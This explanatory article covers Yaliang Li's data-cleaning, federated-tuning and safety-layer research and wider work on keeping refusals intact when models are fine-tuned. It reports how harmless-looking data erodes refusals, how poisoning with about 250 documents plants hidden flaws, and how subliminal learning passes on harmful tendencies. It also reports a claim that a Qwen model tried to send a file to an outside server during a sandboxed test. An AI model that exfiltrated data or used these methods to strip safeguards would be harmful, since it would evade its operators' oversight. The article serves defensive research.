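# Yaliang Li's work on training data, private tuning and safety layers, and what it means for the safety of language models

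## Yaliang Li's research and Alibaba's open models

Yaliang Li is a machine-learning researcher at Tongyi Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Li finished a doctorate in computer science at the University at Buffalo in 2017, worked briefly at the American research offices of Baidu and Tencent, and joined Alibaba in November 2018, in what was then its DAMO Academy. Much of Li's published work has little to do with safety, including papers on database queries, recommendation systems and, more recently, the training of AI agents. Three projects do bear on safety, because they address problems that arise when people adapt an existing language model to their own purposes.

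Data-Juicer (2023) is software for cleaning and combining the text used to train models. FederatedScope-LLM (also 2023) lets several organisations tune one model together while each keeps its own data. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, a paper at the ICLR conference in 2025, describes a way to customise a model while preserving its refusals of harmful requests. Li is a corresponding author, or contact for readers' questions, on Data-Juicer and FederatedScope-LLM, but shares credit with twelve co-authors on the first and nine on the second. Daoyuan Chen, the first author of Data-Juicer, lists it and the wider FederatedScope platform among the projects to which Chen was a founding or core contributor.

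The Safety Layers paper has only four authors. Its title page lists a Chinese university and a research institute, and gives a personal e-mail address for Li. Li works at Alibaba, but the paper is not evidence that Alibaba protects its own models in this way.

Li seems to have given no talks or interviews, and written no essays, about alignment or the risks of AI, so Li's views can only be inferred tentatively from the papers. Li has co-written work on private training, on attacks that trick models into harmful answers, and on unsafe generated images, and so evidently thinks these problems are worth years of effort. It is unclear from the papers whether Li considers the methods sufficient, or what Li thinks about larger dangers from AI. Li has not presented the three projects as one safety programme either. Connecting them is an interpretation, based on the rough order in which someone adapting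 a model runs into the three problems.

### How developers make a model, and how others change it

A language model predicts what comes next in a text using a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers set these weights in stages. During pre-training, they run enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 119 languages and dialects for its Qwen3 models, according to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures. After pre-training, a model writes fluently, but it does not reliably follow instructions and has no tendency to refuse requests.

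The developer then trains the model on chosen examples that pair instructions with good answers and harmful requests with refusals. Developers may also reward the answers that human raters prefer. This training, called alignment, makes a model behave as its makers intend. Alignment also covers qualities such as honesty, but most of the studies around Li's work measure it only by whether a model refuses harmful requests.

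Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. As in the earlier training, a program feeds in examples and adjusts the weights. The ordinary procedure doesn't protect the weights that the model's refusals depend on, so training for a new task can change those too.

Who can do this depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that keeps a model's weights closed runs the model on its own servers and sells access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it.

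### Harmless data can weaken refusals

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, an anonymous conference submission from 2025 or later, describes a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers was enough to compromise a model's safety training. They also found that fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary public collection of instructions and answers, weakened refusals, so a person could do this damage unintentionally.

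The anonymous researchers then measured how strong the effect could get with harmless-looking data. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, a Meta model from 2023 whose score for harmful answers was 0% before any fine-tuning. After training on 100 examples from Alpaca, the score was 41% or 56%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the examples. With Dolly, another public set of instructions, it was 52% or 69%. One hundred openly harmful examples written by Qi and colleagues raised it to 75%, so the worst of the everyday data did almost as much damage.

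How the researchers chose the examples greatly affects what these figures mean. For the lower number in each pair, they used a method by He and colleagues to choose the everyday examples closest to harmful ones in the model's internal representation, its numerical encoding of a text. For the higher number, they used no harmful examples as a guide. With Alpaca, they sorted the collection into 20 clusters of similar items, took a cluster of innocent-looking requests for lists, and drew 100 from it at random. The researchers' explanation is that when the examples closely resemble one another, the model overfits to that one pattern and its earlier safety training erodes.

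These figures are therefore near the bad end of the range. An organisation that fine-tunes on a broad mixture should not expect a jump from 0% to 56%, and a model from 2023 is a poor guide to those that people download in late 2026. The direction of the effect still applies, as does the warning that reading through a dataset for offensive material will not reveal whether it is safe to train on.

A second experiment in the same paper concerned the safety training itself. Companies rarely publish the examples they use for it, so the researchers did their own safety training. They taught the pre-trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions with 52,000 dialogues, mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. The safety examples resembled the data of the later fine-tuning task in only some versions. When the resemblance was high, the later fine-tuning did more damage, by up to about ten percentage points.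 The researchers also ran the comparison on a larger Llama 2, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and a very small Qwen3 model.

They advise developers to keep safety data confidential, because an attacker who has seen it can select fine-tuning data to match. This is a sensible defence, but it also prevents honest organisations from comparing their own data with the safety examples. Testing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning is about the only check they can make at present.

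### What Alibaba releases

Alibaba sells access to its largest models and releases many smaller ones for free. Its Max models were all closed until August 2026, when it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, as reported in Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the licence obliges a business to credit the model if its product has over 100 million active users a month or brings in more than $20 million a month. A company that earns over $50 million a year from a hosted service or coding assistant built on the model must seek a separate licence. The downloadable version also lacked image input and the full model's window of a million tokens, the amount of text it can take in at once. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B was released in full under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive licence.

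Three months later Alibaba went back to keeping the weights of its top model closed. Stan (2026) reported on November 16, in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, that customers can use the new flagship only through Alibaba's own apps and paid interface. In early December the company published the weights of a smaller model from the same generation, described in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). It has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and works with common tools for running models on local machines. The licence is again Apache 2.0, so anyone may download the model, modify it and use it commercially.

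Many people take up such offers. The newsletter AI Central put total downloads of Qwen models from Hugging Face, the main public repository, at over one billion by January 2026, more than for any other family. That total doesn't measure how many copies were fine-tuned, since it can include repeat downloads by the same user and many people presumably run the models unchanged.

### What Alibaba publishes about safety

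Alibaba's *Model Governance* page sets out the company's rules for Qwen. They forbid fraud, the exploitation of children, the promotion of violence and the bypassing of safeguards, among other things. For health care, they require oversight by licensed professionals, with "responsibility always resting with the people and organizations who deploy it". Alibaba enforces the rules through automated checks, human review and user reports, and it may remove content, limit accounts, withdraw access or go to court.

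Alibaba has also published Qwen3Guard, a set of models that classify the safety of prompts and answers. One version does this while the main model is still writing. Alibaba Cloud sells a related service, described in *AgentScope集成AI安全护栏指南*, its guide to adding safety checks to AgentScope, the open-source toolkit for AI agents that Li co-authored. The service inspects the user's message, the answer as it streams out, the finished answer, and whatever the agent passes to its tools. These checks run outside the model, so fine-tuning the model doesn't change them, but they work only if the person running the model includes them. The Alibaba Cloud service also requires sending text to Alibaba's servers for inspection, which is a drawback for anyone with confidential records.

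According to Stan's account of Alibaba's launch announcement for the closed Qwen4-Max, the company removed training data meant to improve skill in cyberattacks, kept data for defensive work such as finding and fixing software flaws, and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The same may not hold for every open model in the family.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Alibaba Cloud a D- overall, or 0.87 out of 4.3, ranking it sixth of nine companies. Alibaba received a D- for safety frameworks and Fs for risk assessment and existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten humanity. Its best mark was a C- for current harms, where it did better than Meta. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, but seven outside reviewers set the grades. They relied largely on public material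 and a questionnaire, which Alibaba did not answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Some of the low score may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor safety practices.

Alibaba and other Chinese developers have published little about the safety of their models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released since 2021 by nine of these developers, including Alibaba. It found published safety results that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results out by launch day. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that the companies may have tested in private. On training data, Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba three of sixteen points in December 2025. One passage it quotes describes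 a system that labelled over 30 trillion tokens for qualities including safety, so that Alibaba could filter and mix them better. The disclosures don't make clear how Alibaba used the safety labels or what data it removed.

Someone about to fine-tune a Qwen model may find no published baseline for that particular model's refusals, and would then have to make the first measurement themselves.

### Who answers for a downloaded copy

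A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, screen the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, close an account, or replace the model overnight with a corrected version, because the model is on its own machines. Open weights are a file that, once saved, can be copied at almost no cost and run without an account or a connection to the maker. If Alibaba discovered a serious fault in Qwen4-35B-A3B next month, it could publish a better version and ask people to switch, but it could not delete the copies they had already saved. Its governance rules mostly rely on sanctions that work on customers. Legal action remains possible in principle, if someone notices the misuse and can trace it.

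Part of the responsibility therefore moves to whoever adapts the model, whatever the maker's rules say. That person chooses the fine-tuning data, decides whether to test the result, and controls the computer on which it runs. In October 2026, Cohere, a rival AI company, said that an open Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing during a trial in an isolated environment, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). This is a competitor's account of its own test and deserves some caution. But blocking a model's outgoing connections takes little effort, and only the person running a downloaded copy can do it.

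Alibaba also keeps part of the responsibility. It chose what went into pre-training, how thoroughly to align the model, and whether to publish the weights, and nobody downstream can change those decisions.

### Three clinics and one other person

Suppose three clinics want a model to draft answers to patients' letters. Each has years of letters and staff replies, but too few to tune a model well on its own. Privacy rules and discretion prevent them from pooling the records. They download an open-weight model about the size of Qwen4-35B-A3B, install it on their own machines, and plan to fine-tune it on the correspondence.

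The old letters are full of names, telephone numbers, duplicates and outdated advice, so someone has to clean them. The clinics then need a way to train a model together without moving the letters. They also need the model to keep refusing requests it should refuse. One patient may ask how many of the prescribed sleeping tablets would be fatal. Another may ask nearly the same thing because a child has just swallowed some, and refusing to answer that patient would also be a failure.

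The clinics have some reason to worry about their data, because letters to a doctor resemble one another, and so do the replies. If the overfitting explanation in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* is right, such similar material could weaken the model's refusals faster than varied material of the same size, even if every letter is harmless. This is a guess, since the researchers did not test medical correspondence, but the clinics can easily check it by asking the model the same harmful questions before and after fine-tuning. Alibaba's rules would in any case require a professional to oversee the replies. A nurse who reads every draft will catch many bad ones, as long as the clinics keep paying for the review.

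Another person might download the same file because they want the refusals gone. The erosion is then the goal, and the experiments with 100 harmful examples suggest that it need not take much data. Somebody has to choose to use Data-Juicer, FederatedScope-LLM or the Safety Layers method. The clinics have every reason to, but this person will skip them or set the data-cleaning software to keep the worst material and discard the rest. Protection against that person has to come before the release, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of pre-training. Alibaba said it did this with data on cyberattacks for a model whose weights it then kept to itself.

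## Filtering the training data

Before the clinics train a model, someone has to turn years of old letters into a clean dataset. Data-Juicer is software for this job, and developers also use it on the far larger collections of web text for pre-training. It takes a data-centric approach, which means improving a model by changing the training data while leaving the model's design and training method unchanged.

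### How Data-Juicer works

The basic unit of *Data-Juicer* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is the operator, a reusable step for processing data. The paper describes more than 50 operators of four types. Formatters load files such as web pages, PDFs and program code and convert them to a common structure. Mappers edit the text, for example by removing headers or repairing garbled characters. Filters calculate a number for each text, such as its length or its share of flagged words, and drop the text if the number falls outside a range the user sets. Deduplicators compare texts and remove copies and near-copies, because these can make training less stable and the model worse.

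A data recipe is a mixture of sources and the operators and settings applied to them. The settings are kept in a configuration file that lists the operators in order, each with its thresholds. Anyone with the file and the same raw data can repeat the cleaning exactly, or change one setting to try a variant.

Good thresholds are hard to guess, so Chen and colleagues built the software around a loop. The user measures the raw data, adjusts the recipe, runs it and measures the result. If the numbers look right, the user trains a model on the cleaned data and compares its benchmark scores with those of reference models whose training data is on record. If the scores are poor, the user goes back and adjusts the recipe. A tool called the tracer shows which texts each filter dropped and what each mapper changed. This may be the most useful part of the system for safety, because a person can read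 the discarded texts and notice a mistake.

The software can also search for a good recipe automatically. In one worked example, it chooses how much to take from each of several datasets to maximise n/N + s, where N is the number of tokens in all the datasets together, n is the number in the mixture, and s is the mixture's average quality score. The score comes from a classifier trained to tell Wikipedia, books and similar writing from ordinary web pages. The formula therefore doesn't penalise dangerous text that is well written. Chen and colleagues point out that users can add other measures to the target, including toxicity, but users have to choose to do so.

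### From text to images and video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Juicer 2.0*, added about 100 operators, most of them for images, video and audio. Some have people label data, and others use a language model to judge texts or write new texts. Users can also describe the cleaning they want in ordinary language and let an AI agent pick the operators. The main experiments measured speed and scale, on up to 12,800 processor cores and about 70 billion samples. The researchers left "a wider range of data governance and safety considerations" to future work.

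In a companion project, *Data-Juicer Sandbox*, which appeared at ICML in 2025, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) sought to reduce the computing needed for the training loop by testing operators on small samples first. They scored a dataset with one filter, sorted it by score and cut it into three equal parts. They then trained a small model on each part and compared it with a model trained on a random sample of the same size. After testing dozens of filters this way, they combined the most promising ones and applied the combination to more data. The method saved a lot of computing. One image-to-text model did better after pre-training on a tenth as many distinct examples, each repeated four times, than after pre-training on the full set.

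One filter in these trials scores how sexually explicit or otherwise unsuitable an image is. The small image-to-text model improved most, by 66% over the random sample, when it trained on the third of the images with the highest scores. Training on the third with the lowest scores improved it by only 7%. The researchers attribute this to the rarity of explicit images, which makes a pool full of them more varied. Video generation did better with low-scoring data, and the explicit pool generally hurt the image-to-text model when the researchers combined it with other filters. Still, a developer who judges quality by the benchmark score alone could select the images that most people would expect a cleaning tool to remove.

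### A recipe for the clinics

Data-Juicer's current documentation, *Operator Schemas 算子提要*, lists 212 operators in eight types. Only a few directly concern safety or privacy. `flagged_words_filter` drops texts in which too large a share of the words appear on a given list. `clean_email_mapper` removes e-mail addresses, `pii_redaction_mapper` redacts personal details, and `pii_llm_suspect_mapper` uses a language model to look for details that the other steps missed. For images and video, there are `image_nsfw_filter`, `video_nsfw_filter` and `image_face_blur_mapper`, which blurs faces.

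Suppose one of the clinics has 20,000 letters, each with the reply a staff member sent. A short recipe might look like this, with invented counts.

| Step | Operator | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| Load the letters and replies | `text_formatter` | 20,000 |
| Black out personal details | `pii_redaction_mapper` | 20,000 |
| Remove near-copies | `document_minhash_deduplicator` | 16,500 |
| Drop very short exchanges | `text_length_filter` | 15,000 |
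| Drop texts with many flagged words | `flagged_words_filter` | 14,900 |

Deduplication catches more near-copies if it runs after names are removed, because two appointment reminders that differ only in the patient's name then become identical. Removing near-copies may also help protect the model's refusals, if very similar examples do erode them faster.

The 14,900 remaining texts include a reply from 2011 that recommends a dose of sleeping tablets doctors now consider too high. It is polite, correctly spelled and of average length, and contains no flagged word. The last filter dropped 100 texts, including a patient's letter bluntly describing a genital infection, along with a nurse's clear and kind answer. The clinic would want its model to learn from that answer. If the filter removes most such exchanges, the model has fewer examples of how to handle an embarrassing question well.

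A more capable filter might get both cases right. `llm_condition_filter` lets the user write a yes-or-no question, which a language model answers for every text. The clinic could ask whether a reply recommends a dose that current guidance advises against, though the answers would depend on how well the model knows that guidance. The clinic would also have to run the model on its own machines to keep the letters in-house.

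### The 2023 results

Chen and colleagues reported that their recipes raised a model's average score on 16 benchmarks by up to 7.45%. This matches the rise from 34.21 to 36.76 points in a small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, after extra training on refined instruction data. Training on the unrefined version brought the model to 35.04, so the refining accounts for about 1.7 points. The refined version was also less than a third the size of the unrefined one.

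For fine-tuning, the reported averages are a 10.3% higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, with 56.8% less data. These averages combine two quite different comparisons. In English, a model tuned on 40,000 examples chosen with Data-Juicer beat the same model tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples 44 times, lost 16 times and tied 100 times. In Chinese, a model tuned on 52,000 chosen examples did about as well as one tuned on 543,000 examples from a collection called Belle, with 33 wins, 28 losses and 99 ties. The models are long out of date, but later work, including the Sandbox trials, also supports the general finding that a smaller and better dataset can match a larger one.

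Only two of the 16 benchmarks come close to measuring harmful behaviour. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, and the model trained on Data-Juicer's recipe scored 33, against 19 and 21 for two rivals. CivilComments tests whether a model can recognise a toxic comment, and all the models scored about 50%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. The researchers showed that their recipes improve quality, but not that they improve safety. None of the three Data-Juicer papers reports testing how often a finished model complies with requests for harmful help.

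### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested safety directly. In *Deep Ignorance*, they asked whether filtering can keep knowledge of a dangerous subject out of a model even after its weights are public. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents on areas of biology that bear on weapons.

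The filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look, and the rest were flagged. The stricter version removed every flagged document, 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept about half of them. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

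The researchers then tested the models on related but harmless biology, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Without a list of options to choose from, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their general abilities showed no loss. When the researchers tried to teach the missing subject back, the filtered models resisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a rival safeguard called circuit breaking. Filtering the pre-training data is therefore one of the few protections that offer some defense against a person who downloads a model to misuse it.

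The protection fails when a prompt includes a passage containing the answer, which the filtered models used without difficulty. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every combination of attacks. They also tried training on deliberately false biology, which should have confused the models further, but it gave no clear benefit and often raised the scores on the dangerous subject. Their exam measures knowledge of facts, which is only part of what a person would need to do harm.

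### Why removing bad text can backfire

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered for harmful content in general. They scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They then gave every model the usual instruction and safety training and fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, a harmless task that can weaken refusals. After this fine-tuning, they measured each model's harmful rate, the share of harmful test questions it answered.

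The harmful rate was 38.8% after training on unfiltered web text, and rose to 43.8% after training only on harmless texts, those that scored 0. The researchers think that a model with no exposure to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Adding text helped. The researchers had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to explain the dangers, which lowered the rate to 33.6%. Invented dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and essays on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%. The rate was lowest, at 8.4%, after they also put warning tags into harmful passages during pre-training. As a further safeguard, the software can use the tags to steer the model away from answers that seem likely to lead to a tag.

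The two studies removed different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about filtering. O'Brien and colleagues took out specialised facts that a model can't easily infer. Many questions in general safety tests don't require such facts. Any fluent model can write a threatening message or a fraudulent e-mail. Whether it does depends on how it has learned to behave, and deleting examples of threats doesn't teach it to behave well. On this reading, a developer should delete rare technical knowledge and, for everyday kinds of harm, add examples of good conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) is consistent with this reading. Adding artificial documents to the pre-training mix improved alignment with little loss of general ability, and didn't obviously require filtering the rest.

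Maini and colleagues used only a very small model, and their account of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones) is inconsistent. Their introduction mentions a modest increase in over-refusal, but their test on 300 harmless requests found none. The clinics can't use either method because both require training a model from scratch, so they depend on whatever Alibaba did in training its model.

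### Finding harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals

The clinics do control their fine-tuning data, but neither a list of flagged words nor a classifier for toxic text will find the benign examples that weaken refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LARF, a method that looks for these examples using the model's internal representations. Yaliang Li is not one of the researchers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces its own representation of the text.

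LARF first finds the layer that matters most for refusals. The researchers strengthened and weakened each layer's weights by 10% and 20%, and counted how many harmless but suspicious-sounding questions the model then refused. In two versions of Llama 3 the 13th layer had the largest effect, and in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 the 18th. They then took a set of harmful questions and recorded that layer's average representation twice, once with harmful answers attached and once with refusals. Each example in the fine-tuning data gets the score

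score = similarity to the harmful average − similarity to the refusal average.

A high score means that this layer represents the example much as it represents compliance with a harmful request, even if the text itself is harmless.

The ranking is good at finding the worst examples. Llama 3.1's harmful rate on a standard test rose from 3.5% to 18.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from Alpaca. It rose to 39% with the 1,000 highest-scoring examples and fell to zero with the 1,000 lowest-scoring. Scoring the whole collection took half an hour on a single graphics processor, which a clinic could easily afford.

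Removing the highest-scoring examples from a real dataset helps much less. Li and colleagues tried it on medical research questions, the closest of their tests to the clinics' work. Compared with a random choice of examples, LARF lowered the rate of harmful responses from 25.75% to 20.5% in Qwen2.5, but only from 11% to 10.25% in Llama 3.1 and from 29.25% to 28.75% in Llama 3. The models answered the medical questions about as well as before. Perhaps many examples in an ordinary dataset each do a little damage, so removing the worst leaves most of it in place. The clinics would lose little by trying LARF, but they would still need a way to protect the refusals during training.

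### What screening cannot catch

Better filters could fix several of the failures above. A filter that uses context could keep the nurse's answer, one with current medical information could drop the outdated dose, and a second pass could find names that the first missed. Other problems would remain even if a filter classified every text correctly.

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, made a model favour owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the numbers. The signal lay in statistical patterns, so the filter had no objectionable content to find. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different origins.

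This matters for Data-Juicer because several of its newer operators use a language model to write or improve training examples. If the clinics had one Qwen model polish the old replies and then tuned a copy of the same model on them, the first model could pass on a fault that nobody could find by reading the replies. The clinics can avoid this by using the replies as the staff wrote them, or by recording which model wrote any artificial text.

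Deliberate sabotage, known as poisoning, is a separate problem. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden flaw. The number hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Filters normally aim to reduce the *proportion* of bad data, and one that catches 99% of it does that very well. If the absolute number matters, though, the bad data it misses in a very large collection may be enough for an attack. A better filter makes an attack harder, but only a nearly perfect one could rule it out. The planted flaw only made the models produce gibberish, and more dangerous behaviour may be harder to plant.

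Developers also cannot count on good data to dilute the bad. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found in small models that poisoned data with little effect by itself could create a hidden flaw once they added clean data. A filter that examines texts one at a time cannot detect this, because the harm comes from the combination. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

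The clinics are less exposed to sabotage than a company that trains on the open web, because they know where their letters came from. Recording each text's origin may protect them better than adding another filter.

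## Tuning on private data that stays with its owners

After cleaning their letters, the three clinics still have to train one model together without showing each other the records. They can do this with federated learning, in which each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes in the model to a server, which combines them. In *FederatedScope-LLM*, Kuang, Qian and colleagues (2023) describe software they built to do this for language models.

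### One round of training

Fine-tuning all of a model's weights would mean sending all of them back and forth. The clients therefore usually train an adapter, a small set of added parameters, while the original model stays fixed. FederatedScope-LLM offers several kinds, of which LoRA did best in the tests. LoRA leaves a large matrix of weights, W₀, unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

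W = W₀ + BA

In Meta's LLaMA-7B, W₀ might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they have 65,536 numbers in total, about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.

The clients begin with identical copies of the model. In each round, the server sends them the current adapter. Each client trains it on its own records for a set number of steps (30 in the main experiments) and sends it back. The server then averages the adapters, giving more weight to clients with more data:

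θ_new = (n₁/n)·θ₁ + (n₂/n)·θ₂ + … + (n_K/n)·θ_K

Here θ₁ is the adapter from the first client, n₁ is that client's number of records, K is the number of clients and n is the total number of records. If three clinics have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 letters, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they return values of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 for one parameter, its new value is 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.34. This procedure is called federated averaging. The server sends out the result and the next round begins. Kuang and colleagues ran 500 rounds.

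Sending all of LLaMA-7B would mean transferring 28 gigabytes in each direction. At 100 megabits per second, the download and upload would each take about 37 minutes, or 75 minutes per round. (The paper gives the speed as 100 "MBps", which normally means megabytes, but a round would then take about nine minutes.) Over 500 rounds, the transfers alone would take 26 days.

Sending an adapter takes seconds. If LoRA modifies two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, a common choice, the adapter has 4.2 million parameters, or about 17 megabytes at four bytes each. Kuang and colleagues measured a slightly larger message, 21.4 megabytes, which takes 3.4 seconds to send both ways, or about half an hour over 500 rounds. Training an adapter also needs much less memory than training the full model, a little over 28 gigabytes compared with at least 112.

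The software has an option for clients who aren't allowed to see the full model, for instance because its owner sells access to it. The server sends the clients a cruder copy with some of the middle layers removed. They train only the first two and last two layers, which the owner can then put back into the original. With a fifth of the middle layers missing, the tuned model scored 7% on a coding test, compared with 13% for ordinary federated LoRA. With half of them missing, it scored almost zero. The option protects the model's owner, and the clients' records stay with them whether or not it is used.

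### What the benchmarks measured

Kuang and colleagues built three datasets to imitate different groups of clients. In the first, nine clients each had exercises in one programming language. In the second, eight clients each had one type of language task, such as summarising or answering questions. In the third, three clients each had a random share of a set of school mathematics problems. The table compares the scores of LLaMA-7B tuned with LoRA across the clients with those from training on all the data in one place and from each client training alone.

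| Test | Clients | Pooled data | Federated | Each client alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 9 | 13.5 | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| General language | 8 | 46.3 | 46.6 | 44.0 |
| Mathematics | 3 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 11.9 |

Federated training did about as well as training on pooled data, and two to three points better than each owner training alone. The scores are very low by current standards, but the comparison is encouraging for organisations that can't pool their records.

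None of the three benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. The general language score averages 16 tests, including the two on popular falsehoods and toxic comments that came closest to measuring safety in the Data-Juicer experiments. Kuang and colleagues also made a faster, four-test version that omits both. LLaMA-7B had no safety training, so the experiments could not have shown a loss of refusals.

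They did find that a model's error on held-out training data was a poor guide to its benchmark scores. Clients who watch only that error could therefore choose poor settings without noticing, and they would learn even less from it about refusals.

### Why keeping records at home is not enough

An adapter can reveal the data that a client trained it on. Someone who has the adapter from before and after a client's turn can check which sentences became more probable under the model, and so guess what was in the client's records. *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024) notes that earlier research had shown such leaks from federated updates. The finished model can also leak data, because language models sometimes memorise parts of their training text and repeat them to users.

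Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a computation reveals. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for exceptions, usually 1 in 100,000 in the studies below. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the clinics trained on a particular letter. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can raise this to at most 73% when ε is 1, but to 99.8% when ε is 6. These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn far less. Still, an ε of 6 is a weak guarantee by itself.

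The definition also protects single records, so people who contributed several may get weaker protection. For a patient who wrote ten letters, the worst-case ε is ten times as large as for a single letter.

The standard way to train with this guarantee is DP-SGD. For each example, the program calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights to improve the model on that example. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit, adds up the gradients in a batch, and adds random noise scaled to the limit. The noise hides whether any one example was present, but makes learning less accurate. If the clients trust the server, it can add the noise for them. Otherwise, each client has to add noise before sending anything.

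### Averaging adapters and adding noise

In *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024), Sun, Yaliang Li and colleagues studied the case where clients don't trust the server. They found that LoRA works poorly with both averaging and noise, because the change it makes to the model is a product of two matrices.

The problem occurs even if A and B are single numbers. If one client returns B = 1 and A = 4, and another returns B = 4 and A = 1, each update would change the weight by 4. But the server averages the Bs and the As separately, gets 2.5 for both, and changes the weight by their product, 6.25. If one client instead returns B = 2 and A = 2, and the other returns B = −2 and A = −2, each update would again change the weight by 4, but the averages are zero and the model doesn't change.

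FFA-LoRA solves this by freezing A at its random starting value and training only B. If A is always 2, and two clients return B = 2 and B = 3, their changes are 4 and 6. The server averages B to 2.5 and gets a change of 5, the correct average. Freezing A also halves the traffic, and it prevents the noise in one matrix from multiplying the noise in the other.

Sun and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, with three clients that had very different data. In the hardest task, MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so random guessing would score about 33%.

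| Privacy level | Ordinary LoRA | FFA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| No added privacy | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| ε = 6 | 39.5% | 78.8% |
| ε = 3 | 35.8% | 77.4% |
| ε = 1 | 33.8% | 75.1% |

On MNLI, the strongest privacy level lowered FFA-LoRA's accuracy by ten percentage points, while ordinary LoRA learned nothing at that level. However, MNLI is the most favorable case for FFA-LoRA. On a simpler task, judging whether a film review is positive, the two methods were within half a point of each other at every privacy level.

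Others have had less success with FFA-LoRA, which did no better than LoRA in the experiments of *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication*, with or without privacy. In those experiments the server limited the size of the updates, so the clients had to trust it, which may explain the difference. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) introduces LA-LoRA, which outperformed the earlier private versions. The clinics would do better to start with LA-LoRA than with FFA-LoRA.

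### Private tuning with less memory

DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes a lot of memory. A clinic without a large enough machine might rent one from a cloud company, but it would then have to send its letters there. In *Unlocking the Power of Differentially Private Zeroth-order Optimization for Fine-tuning LLMs*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), again including Li, worked on a method that avoids gradients altogether. The experiments had a single data holder, so they apply to each clinic separately and don't show how well the method would work in a federation.

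The program picks a random direction, moves all the weights slightly that way, and measures the model's error on an example. It then does the same in the opposite direction. The difference between the two errors shows which way to move and roughly how far. This difference is a single number for each example, so the program limits its size, totals the results for the batch, and adds noise to that one total instead of to millions of weights.

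*On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that the random choice of direction does not provide differential privacy by itself, so the added noise is still needed.

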